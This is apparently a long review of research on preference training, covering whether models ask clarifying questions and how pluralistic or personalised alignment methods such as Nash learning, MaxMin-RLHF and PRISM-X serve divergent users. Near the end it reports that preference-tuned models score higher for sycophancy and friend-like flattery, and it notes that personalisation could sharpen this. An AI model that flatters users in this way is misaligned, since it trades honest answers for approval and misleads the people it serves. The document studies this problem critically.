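The best-known evidence that preference training discourages questions comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). It uses human conversations in which one person comforted, taught or tried to persuade another. GPT-3.5 was given each conversation up to one of that person's turns and wrote the turn instead. Human supporters asked for clarification in 3.05% of their turns, while GPT-3.5 never did in that role. Human teachers asked in 3.77% of their turns, compared with 0.57% for GPT-3.5.

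To test whether training was responsible, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, saving copies along the way. They used κ to measure how closely the model matched the human supporters in when it asked for clarification. κ fell as DPO went on, with a correlation of −0.78 between κ and training steps.

That result is fragile because the model hardly ever asked for clarification. It did so in 0.47% of turns after fine-tuning and 0.93% after DPO, so the raw rate didn't fall. The κ values were 0.12 and 0.10, with margins of error larger than the values.

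Shaikh and colleagues also searched UltraFeedback and found questions in 13.77% of preferred responses and 18.35% of dispreferred ones, a difference far too large to be chance in a dataset of that size. But GPT-4 supplied the ratings, so the gap shows what an AI model rewarded, not what people wanted. They also counted every question, including follow-ups that had nothing to do with an unclear request. And weaker answers might contain more questions, so GPT-4 could have marked them down for other flaws.

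Human labels provide some evidence too. The researchers tested Llama 7B models that other developers had trained on human feedback, including HH-RLHF. The combined rate of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I understand" fell by an average of 7% after PPO and 12% after DPO, and agreement with people about when to use them fell by about 40%. This fits the claim that human preference data makes models check their understanding less often, though the averages don't isolate clarifying questions.

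### How LLM judges treat them

Replacing annotators with an LLM judge doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions used in Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). But on the most sharply divided pairs the rate was 65.0%, about the same as when they agreed.

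A judge is sometimes right to name a winner, since a three-to-one split has one, but it matters more whether the judge favours one way of handling unclear requests. To test this, the researchers took underspecified prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. GPT-4o separated answers that covered several interpretations from clarifying questions. The judge gave the answers covering several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, and the clarifying questions 6.94.

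Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as bias, since both approaches are valid. But the judge scored single replies, and an answer that covers several readings of the request already contains something the user can use. The judge may have scored the clarifying question lower for that reason, as an annotator would. The two averages also come from different replies, which may have differed in quality in other ways.

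The researchers ran their classifier over five leading models' answers to each prompt in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and the clarifying reply lost in five. If each outcome were a coin toss, five or more losses in six would happen about 11% of the time. The judge showed a clearer preference in the 21 prompts where some models complied and others refused, choosing the complying response every time.

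Zhang and colleagues propose that benchmark developers find divisive prompts in this way, have people examine them, and then remove them from general evaluations. This would stop a benchmark from penalising a model that follows a consistent policy of asking for clarification. It would also remove many of the prompts on which asking is most useful, so a model that never asks would not be penalised either. The flagged prompts might be better used in a separate test where the judge can see what happens after the model asks its question.

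### Scoring the answer that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi built a training method around the later answer. Their example is a question about football, which some users mean as American football and others as soccer. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one sense of the word. The method compares such direct answers with clarifying questions as follows:

1. Take a question for which human annotators have recorded several correct answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
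2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each clarifying question, have a second model write the reply that each simulated user would give, such as "I mean soccer."
4. Have the model answer again with that reply in view.
5. Check whether each user got the answer they expected, and average the results over users. Score the direct answer against the same users.
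6. Rank the candidates by their scores, putting the direct answer first in a tie, and use the ranking as preference pairs for DPO.

If two simulated football fans mean different sports, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 0.5. A question that separates the two sports scores 1 if the model then answers both fans correctly. An irrelevant question leaves the model guessing and will usually score no more than 0.5. The direct answer wins ties, so the method doesn't reward questions that fail to improve the result.

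The averaging in the fifth step avoids the voting problem. The paper describes choosing the response that most users prefer, but its formula averages success across users instead. Suppose three of five users mean X. For those three, a direct answer that assumes X and a clarifying question both lead to the right answer, so the tie rule gives their votes to the direct answer, which wins three to two. Averaging gives the direct answer 0.6 and the question 1. Each user's success is measured on the same scale from 0 to 1, so the two users who would get a wrong answer count fully. A shared scale is reasonable for factual questions, but it would be much harder to put everyone's taste in tone or length on one.

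The formula has two weaknesses. It penalizes asking only in a tie, so it would favor a question that raises success from 90% to 91%. A developer could fix this by subtracting a penalty for asking. The method also creates one user for each distinct answer, however common that answer is. Garden moles and skin moles would count equally even if 95% of people meant garden moles, and training would encourage a question that hardly anyone needed.

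The researchers tested the method on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the recorded answers it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Replies per request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
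| Always asks, one-turn preference labels | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, two-turn preference labels | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, two-turn preference labels | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Two-turn labels improved F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over one-turn labels. The one-turn labels came from Starling, a reward model trained on ordinary single-reply preferences. The researchers used Starling to rank clarifying questions only against each other, never against direct answers. So the result shows that one-turn labels are poor at identifying the most useful question, but not that training on them makes a model stop asking questions.

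Some of the gain may also come from the simulated users. Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, which should need no clarification. The researchers conclude that asking can help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but other replies could still have contained hints.

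The method was better at teaching models how to ask clarifying questions than when to ask them. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of questions directly and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for a random selection of the same share. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the random selection.

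### Recognising ambiguity without asking

A model can fail to ask because it doesn't notice a second meaning, or because it notices but answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, including ambiguous ones such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the questions directly, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

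Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which makes their recognition of ambiguous ones less impressive. GPT-4 tended the other way, judging roughly 90% of clear questions correctly but at most 27% of ambiguous ones. Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to show what they recognise because training rewards confident answers, but they didn't test the effect of training. The models they studied, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

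More recent models have a similar default. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous factual questions, database queries and chart requests. In a database query, for instance, "senior" employees could refer to age, rank or time at the company. A simulated user had a fixed list of preferences and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Without special instructions, both models usually tried to answer straight away.

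The researchers then changed GPT-5.4's instructions. On the factual questions, the results per conversation were:

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

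Telling the model to ask clarifying questions reduced wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but conversations became more than twice as long and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. In some conversations, GPT-5.4 kept asking finer questions about a point the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm something it had correctly understood. The detailed advice, developed from examples of such mistakes, gave the best balance, but about six in ten conversations still contained at least one mistake. All the requests in this test were ambiguous, so the test can't show how often the same advice would lead to needless questions about clear requests.

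### Rewards for asking well

Prompting leaves the model's training unchanged. Several groups have instead used reinforcement learning to reward questions that recover missing information. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, start with a complete question and remove details that affect the answer. One example describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and sudden chest pain, which becomes "A patient presents with chest pain." A checklist records what is missing, and a judge model rewards each turn:

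- Answering before the final turn costs 2 points.
- A question that targets nothing on the checklist costs 0.8.
- A question that targets some of the missing details earns 0.8, and one that targets all of them earns 1.
- On the final turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and another question costs 2.

This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. The share of final answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. It still rarely asked redundant questions (3% of cases).

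The model also began to ask clarifying questions when requests were already clear. On IN3, a separate set of tasks, it had originally answered every clear request directly, but after training it did so only 62.5% of the time. That figure may come from only eight tasks, since all the results for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth. Still, the side effect makes sense, because the training questions were all incomplete and the reward always penalised an early answer. The model therefore had little reason to learn when an immediate answer was right.

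Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question. The reward for usefulness compares two probabilities from a fixed copy of the model:

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without that reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 before adding it to the reward. They calculate the gain from the copy's probabilities because those of the model in training change as it learns.

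The reward for timing uses labels that say which questions are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, but earns no bonus for answering one directly. The final answer is scored separately. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model produced these results:

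| Rewards in addition to the final answer | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and timing | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| Usefulness only | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Timing only | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

The last row shows that a model may not learn to ask questions if it is allowed to ask but scored only on its final answer. If it almost never asks at the start of training, there are few chances to reinforce questions that help. The timing reward mostly changed how often the model asked, while the usefulness reward improved the answers that followed. For example, one user requested a company's operating loss carryforward without giving a year. A model that relied only on a prompt asked for "more context" and still got the answer wrong. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

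The model asks for clarification on 26% of PACIFIC's clear questions, and only 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, about 60% of the conversations in which the model asks for clarification concern a question that was already clear. A good balance on one kind of request also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. On NQ Open, the model asked for clarification on only 9.4% of questions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it doesn't ask too much, but annotators have labelled about 56% of that dataset's questions ambiguous, so it may be asking too little.

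### Agents that ask too much

An agent that works for an hour on a vague instruction can waste much more effort than a chatbot that guesses wrong, but each question interrupts someone. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from long tasks, such as repairing software and using office tools, and let agents question a simulated user. An instruction might be "Send the report to the team", without specifying which team or whether to use email or chat.

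With this option available, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts at a set of 100 incomplete tasks. Being able to ask raised the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by the same 32 points, from 39% to 71%, with about half as many questions. An LLM judge decided that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, compared with 22% for Sonnet 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

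Those judgments would be more convincing if they had been checked against human labels. Asking often was sometimes worthwhile. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and completed 22 percentage points more tasks than it had without help. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and completed no more tasks than it had without help, though it had started from a higher baseline than GPT-5.2. All these models have since had successors.

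The results also limit how much of the problem preference training can explain. If it made models generally unwilling to ask, we wouldn't expect GPT-5.2 to use the option to ask in nearly every attempt. Developers may have trained agents differently from chatbots, or having a tool for asking may itself encourage questions. Either way, a model's willingness to ask evidently depends heavily on the setting.

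Pu and colleagues also found that an agent can adjust how many questions it asks if it is told how available the user is. When they told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help and that it shouldn't guess, it asked 266 questions over 300 trials and its average progress score rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. Fewer than half as many questions produced about two thirds of the gain, which suggests that the agent skipped many of the less useful ones.

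### Asking, assuming or answering both

Besides guessing silently or asking a question, a model can respond to an unclear request by stating its assumption. For example, it can explain how to remove garden moles and ask the user to say if they meant a mole on their skin. It can also answer both readings.

The 60/40 illustration made silent guessing look as bad as possible, because a wrong answer was worth nothing and the user never corrected it. Suppose that stating the assumption lets the other 40% correct the model at a cost of 0.2, and that reading an answer to both questions costs everyone 0.05:

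| Reply | Worth to the 60% who mean X | Worth to the 40% who mean Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X without comment | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Answer X and state the assumption | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Answer both readings | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Stating the assumption beats asking here as long as the penalty for a correction is below 0.25. It also has an advantage with voters, because the minority has a strong reason to vote for it. The majority has little reason to vote against it, since they do almost as well with it as with a silent guess.

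A different request could reverse the order. Answering every reading works for two kinds of mole but would be tedious for six. Stating an assumption helps only if the user notices it and can still change course. Someone given last year's financial figure instead of this year's may copy it into a report without checking, and an agent that has deleted the wrong files can't restore them by explaining what it assumed. Asking makes most sense in cases like these, particularly when no reading is much more likely than the others.

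There is little evidence on which approach users prefer. The judge gave multiple-reading answers 8.48 and questions 6.94, but it saw only one turn. Dutta and colleagues didn't test multiple-reading answers separately, and argue that each reading in such an answer is another assumption. But a user can skip a paragraph about the wrong mole more easily than they can notice that an answer left out the right one. A fair comparison would show real users the whole conversation under each approach and record whether they got what they needed and how much effort it took.

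Developers have given models written guidance on this choice for some time. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, lists the default behaviours in the first version of OpenAI's rules for its models, including "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the wider aim of making models useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers.

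A model still needs to learn when a question is "necessary", which depends on how likely the most common reading is, how much trouble a wrong guess would cause and how much the user minds being asked. A written rule can't specify these for every request. If the reward comes from one-turn votes, training may also keep teaching the model to answer first, regardless of the rule.

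## Ways to serve more than one want

A model can serve different wants within one conversation by asking a clarifying question or answering two readings of a request. A developer can also change the training, because preference data doesn't have to be merged into one score. The alternatives range from methods that need only anonymous votes to methods that learn each user's tastes.

### Keeping the split in the votes

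The simplest change is to keep every vote and optimise only weakly, so that the model's outputs roughly follow the split among annotators. A developer can also train on the vote shares directly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested this with 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. On one question, 53.8% of respondents called education spending a top priority and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority. Jo trained a small Llama model to reproduce all the shares, not just the most popular answer. On questions kept out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Using one adjusted temperature for every question reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11,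 but that requires knowing the public's answers in advance.

Training a model to match one set of shares can make it worse at other tasks. After Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost much of its creative ability on unrelated tasks.

Weak optimisation also preserves errors in the same way it preserves minority tastes. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a correct reply to one with an error, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. At β = 1, the trained policy still writes the error 5% of the time. Stronger optimisation would remove the error, but also most of the minority's preferred style.

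Using several reward models can preserve differences in taste while still discouraging errors. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of models whose combined choices match the annotators' split. For example, one model with 60% of the weight might favour short replies and another with 40% might favour long ones, while both penalise errors. The developer can then optimise a policy strongly for each model and choose between the two policies at random. Errors become rare, and users still get both short and long replies. Someone who wants a particular length will still often get the other one, so this suits creative work and repeated use better than a single factual request.

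### Nash learning

A single score puts all responses in one order, but majority preferences can't always be ordered this way. Suppose 60% of people prefer a table to a list, 70% prefer a list to paragraphs, and 55% prefer paragraphs to a table. These majorities form a cycle even if each person ranks the three formats consistently. A Bradley–Terry model puts the list first, with a Borda score of 0.55, although most people prefer the table to the list.

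Nash learning from human feedback trains on the pairwise preferences without turning them into scores. It compares two policies by the chance that a random annotator prefers the first policy's response to the second's, written P(π ≻ π′). It then looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest rival:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

In the example, the solution is to write a table 57% of the time, paragraphs 29% and a list 14%. No other strategy beats this mixture in more than half of comparisons. For a real language model, developers approximate the solution through self-play, in which the model's responses are compared with those of its earlier versions.

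Nash learning also has a strong welfare guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report that its worst-case distortion grows as η/2, the slowest rate any method can achieve, where η again measures how consistently people choose. The guarantee still holds when training penalizes drift from the starting model, provided the comparison is with policies that stay equally close to that model. Ordinary RLHF can do exponentially worse under such a penalty.

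But Nash learning doesn't preserve variety when one response beats every rival. Take the population in which 55% of people prefer the short reply to both the medium and the long one. If a policy writes the short reply with probability q, a rival that always writes it wins this share of comparisons:

0.5q + 0.55(1 − q)

That is more than half unless q = 1, so the Nash solution always gives the short reply, which the other 45% rank last. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote would favour the medium reply, which nobody ranks last.

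A drift penalty brings back some variety, and a larger penalty brings back more. Suppose the only options are the short and medium replies, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. The short reply then makes up 56% of the output with a penalty multiplier of 0.2, and over 99% with a multiplier of 0.01.

### Serving groups

To serve the 45% as well, a developer needs to know which votes belong together. If annotators' groups are known, the developer can fit a reward model for each group. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, then trains the policy for whichever group it serves worst:

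maximise over π: the minimum over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)]

This can leave everyone else much worse off. In one of the earlier examples, 55% of users valued the short reply at 1, the medium one at 0.1 and the long one at 0, while the other 45% valued them at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The max-min policy writes the medium reply 91% of the time and the short one 9%, which gives both groups 0.18. Always writing the short reply would give an average of 0.55. The loss is much smaller when both groups like the compromise. If they value the medium reply at 0.9 and 1, the max-min policy gives each group 0.91, and the best possible average is 0.945.

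The method also needs scores that are comparable across groups. Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores have meaning, so adding 100 to every score in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but make that group look far better served. Measuring each group's improvement over the starting model would remove this offset, but it wouldn't show whether a one-point improvement matters equally to both groups.

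Membership of a group is also a crude guide to what someone wants. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use details about each person instead. Their example is the question "What is a star?", which a five-year-old and a science student would want answered differently. The score is

r = xᵀΘφ

where x lists facts about the user, φ lists features of the prompt and response, and Θ is a table of weights for every combination of the two. With 20 user facts and 4,096 response features, Θ has 81,920 entries. Lee and colleagues assume that a few underlying factors, such as a taste for simple explanations, account for most of the table. With two factors, it needs only 8,232 numbers. In their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, that saving allows about a tenth as much data for the same guarantee.

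This approach could also help when annotators differ from users, for instance if college students label the data for a product meant for small children. But it can adapt only to differences that the recorded facts predict. Two students of the same age and education may still want answers of very different lengths.

### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Some methods look for hidden types of annotator in the votes themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes procedures that infer annotators' types while training a separate policy for each type. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, start with many random reward models and filter them. They shuffle the recorded preferences, discard the models that get the first preference wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one model remains.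 If every remaining model gets a preference wrong, they skip that preference.

When two preferences conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle usually decides which candidates survive, so repeating with new shuffles keeps reward models for both sides. The researchers then make small random changes to the survivors and filter again. They prove that, if preferences contain no noise, no other policy can satisfy all the recorded preferences that a group's best policy satisfies, plus others. The proof doesn't guarantee that the search will find that best policy. With real annotators, a reward model could survive partly because it fits someone's careless clicks.

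A distributional reward model can't replace such a set, because it describes each response separately. It might predict that people are divided over a short reply about necklaces and over a short reply about moles, but not whether the same people like both. This limitation matters for serving someone consistently across many requests, though Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that it doesn't matter for judging the risk of a single response.

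### One comparison or two

Hidden types can be impossible to recover if each annotator supplies only one judgment. In one population, half the people might want long answers and half short ones, while hardly anyone cares about layout. In another, half might want lists and half paragraphs, while hardly anyone cares about length. Both populations would split evenly between a long list and a short paragraph, and also between a long paragraph and a short list.

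Asking the same person both questions shows how the two populations differ. In the first, people who chose the long list also choose the long paragraph. In the second, people who chose the long list choose the short list. Each question's totals are the same in both populations, so finding out whether people disagree about length or format requires linking each person's two answers.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a much more general version of this result. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average value, but not to show how unequally people benefit from it. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes. One can also be enough to recover it if people report whether their preference is strong and the researcher controls how large the differences between responses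 are.

These results require each person's value for a response to be a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights on every prompt. The researcher must be able to pose comparisons that vary the features in any direction, and have access to a large population. Everyone's tastes must also have the same overall strength, which helps explain why one comparison can reveal average value here even though earlier results showed that votes generally can't.

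Without that structure, two comparisons may not be enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) allows each person's values to differ freely from task to task. Even ranking models by average value then requires the same person to repeat the same comparison. The number of repeats grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two models. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas it roughly quadruples the number required by a simpler method in the paper.

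Methods that use repeated answers from the same person assume that each answer is an independent draw, which isn't true of someone who remembers the first one. Existing data also has few votes per person. In an Arena dataset from January 2024, about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes were not necessarily on the same task.

Anonymous data is even worse because, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate how much users differ in their preference between two responses. Recording who gave each label would be an easy improvement. In MultiPref, for instance, linking each annotator's labels gives far more than two comparisons per person, though its 189 annotators are a small sample of the public.

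### Adapting to one person

Linked labels are not always available, and a new user has no history. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, first find the main ways in which chosen and rejected options differ across an anonymous crowd. Each becomes a direction, such as "longer", and the method also keeps its opposite, "shorter". A new user then answers a few comparisons, and each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts the answers:

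weight ∝ exp(average of log σ(direction · (chosen − rejected)))

Suppose "longer" and "shorter" are the only directions, the options in each comparison differ by one unit of length, and the user always picks the shorter one. The weights are then 73% for "shorter" and 27% for "longer". Because the formula averages over answers, the weights are the same after twenty answers as after one.

Kalra and colleagues tested this on simulated driving and robot tasks, where users might weigh speed and avoiding collisions differently. They report that it predicted users' preferences better than an earlier method that needs annotators' identities. They trained a new policy for each user, which would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users. A chatbot could instead use the personal reward to choose among several draft replies, although nobody has yet shown that this method works for conversation.

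The best evidence on chatbots comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who tested personalisation on the people whose preferences they had trained on. They invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- A generic version of Llama 3.1 8B.
- The same model after DPO on the ratings of all PRISM participants.
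- A personalised model, which also learned ten artificial tokens for each participant and placed them before the prompt. Each set of tokens mixed components shared by all participants, so that the model could learn from a short history.
- A generic Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions. The description gave either demographic facts or those facts and a summary of past preferences by GPT-4o.

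| Model | Chosen as best after one response | Rating compared with the generic model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuning on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Tuning on pooled preferences accounted for most of the gain. The personalised model's ratings were 1.5 points higher than the pooled model's. Its lead was at the edge of statistical significance for the first response and not significant when participants ranked the models after full conversations.

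Personalisation might do more for style than these results suggest. The models in the original PRISM study had instructions to stay under 50 words, so participants had little chance to show that they liked long answers. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people may have returned to the same topics, in which case the pooled model had already learned what they tended to want. A large benefit for a few people is also possible even if the average gain is small. If one user in ten gained 15 points and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 1.5.

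Response length explains part of the ranking. First responses averaged about 355 characters for the two tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with a written description. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjusting for length, the model with the written description no longer did significantly worse than the generic model on choices and rankings, while the personalised model kept a significant advantage.

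### Learning a style or asking for it

The poor result for written descriptions doesn't show that learned personalisation beats asking for a style. A description such as a person's age and job leaves the model to infer how that person likes answers written, while a request such as "Keep it under 100 words and don't use lists" leaves much less to infer. Kirk and colleagues didn't test a plain request like this. They also warn that they didn't optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better on stronger models than on the small ones they used.

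A plain request is a good way to change length, layout and tone because it works from the first message and the user can see and change it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but do not easily change how it reasons. That limitation matters less here because much of what people want to change about a house style is on the surface.

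Learned personalisation is more useful when people can't describe what they like, or don't know that they could ask for it. Someone may prefer one explanation to another without being able to say that it's because a concrete example came before the definition. A model could learn that preference from the person's choices if it had enough reliable ones.

The number of choices a model needs to learn a user's preference depends on how consistently that user chooses. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and a new user picks the long reply three times. If people choose their preferred length 80% of the time, there is a 98% chance that this user wants long answers. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the chance is 69%. A model would need a separate set of choices to learn each preference, but users could state their preferences directly on a settings page.

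People seem to prefer being asked what they want to having it inferred. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit judgments or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That figure may be too high, because Wu's experiment with switched answers showed that people readily accept a choice presented as their own. Nearly half edited the description when given the chance, usually only slightly.

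### The case for personalisation and its costs

Gârbacea argues that training on merged preferences serves an average user who may not exist. People whose preferences on formality, detail and tone are all in the minority get a model that suits them badly on all three. Personalisation could improve their answers without making anyone else's worse. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

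The strongest objection from *PRISM-X* is that a model trained on a varied population already gave real users most of the benefit. Gârbacea anticipates a version of this "good enough" argument and replies that satisfied users have nothing better to compare with. The participants in *PRISM-X* did have a comparison, and on average they saw little difference. Gârbacea's reply is more convincing for people far from the majority, because an average can hide their results.

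Simulated users are a poor way to find out what a particular person wants. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the real conversations, it picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulation was better at recovering the broad order of the models, so it could help a developer reject a bad method.

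Gârbacea is right that computing costs are manageable, since one graphics processor can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a shared model. Collecting enough data about each person is harder. Sharing components between users helps, as in the personalised model in *PRISM-X*, but it works less well for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation, because the dataset contains fewer users like them.

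Privacy risks rise with the amount of data. Gârbacea acknowledges that even harmless-looking preferences about style and topics can reveal a person's politics, health or finances. A stored request for short answers reveals very little by comparison, and the user can delete it.

Preference training encourages flattery with or without personalisation. On ten-point scales, the two tuned models in *PRISM-X* scored 0.5 higher than the others for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, and 0.6 higher for acting like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, and this held after adjusting for response length. A personalised model could make this worse by learning which kind of praise works on a particular person, although the study doesn't show that its personalised model flattered people more than the pooled one.

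A model that adapts to someone's opinions could keep confirming them. Gârbacea points out that a shared model has the opposite problem, citing a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The proposed answer is to personalise within limits and deliberately include other viewpoints, though a preference about bullet points needs no such safeguard.

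Unstable preferences are harder to deal with. Gârbacea replies that they call for more sophisticated models that can separate lasting tastes from situational ones. That works when the changes have a pattern, as when someone wants short answers at work and long ones at home, but not when a person chooses at random. The evidence lies between these extremes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, most PluriHarms participants' ratings of prompts on one theme were more consistent than random sets of their own ratings, but the degree varied widely. A sensible system would therefore stay close to the shared default until a user's choices showed a clear pattern.

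### What a shared default must settle

Some parts of a response shouldn't vary with a user's taste. Gârbacea would let users choose tone, length, format and technical level, but would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, Gârbacea would allow personalisation only if users can see and control it. A single request can involve both taste and safety. A user can reasonably ask for a one-sentence answer about a medicine, but that sentence may still need to include a warning.

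Personal settings leave many requests ambiguous, so the model still needs a policy on when to ask a clarifying question. A user with a standing preference for brevity may ask for a thorough report, and the model needs a shared rule for which instruction takes priority. When several people will read the same answer, such as a notice to a whole school, the writer's favourite style may not suit the readers.

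New users and people who never change a setting also depend on the default. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and the default is short. If half of the other 40% change the setting, the share of users who get the length they want rises from 60% to 80%. Three quarters of those who keep the default now want short answers. If the developer kept training the default on everyone's votes, it would be counting people who no longer use it. Training only on the remaining users' votes would push the default further towards the majority's style.
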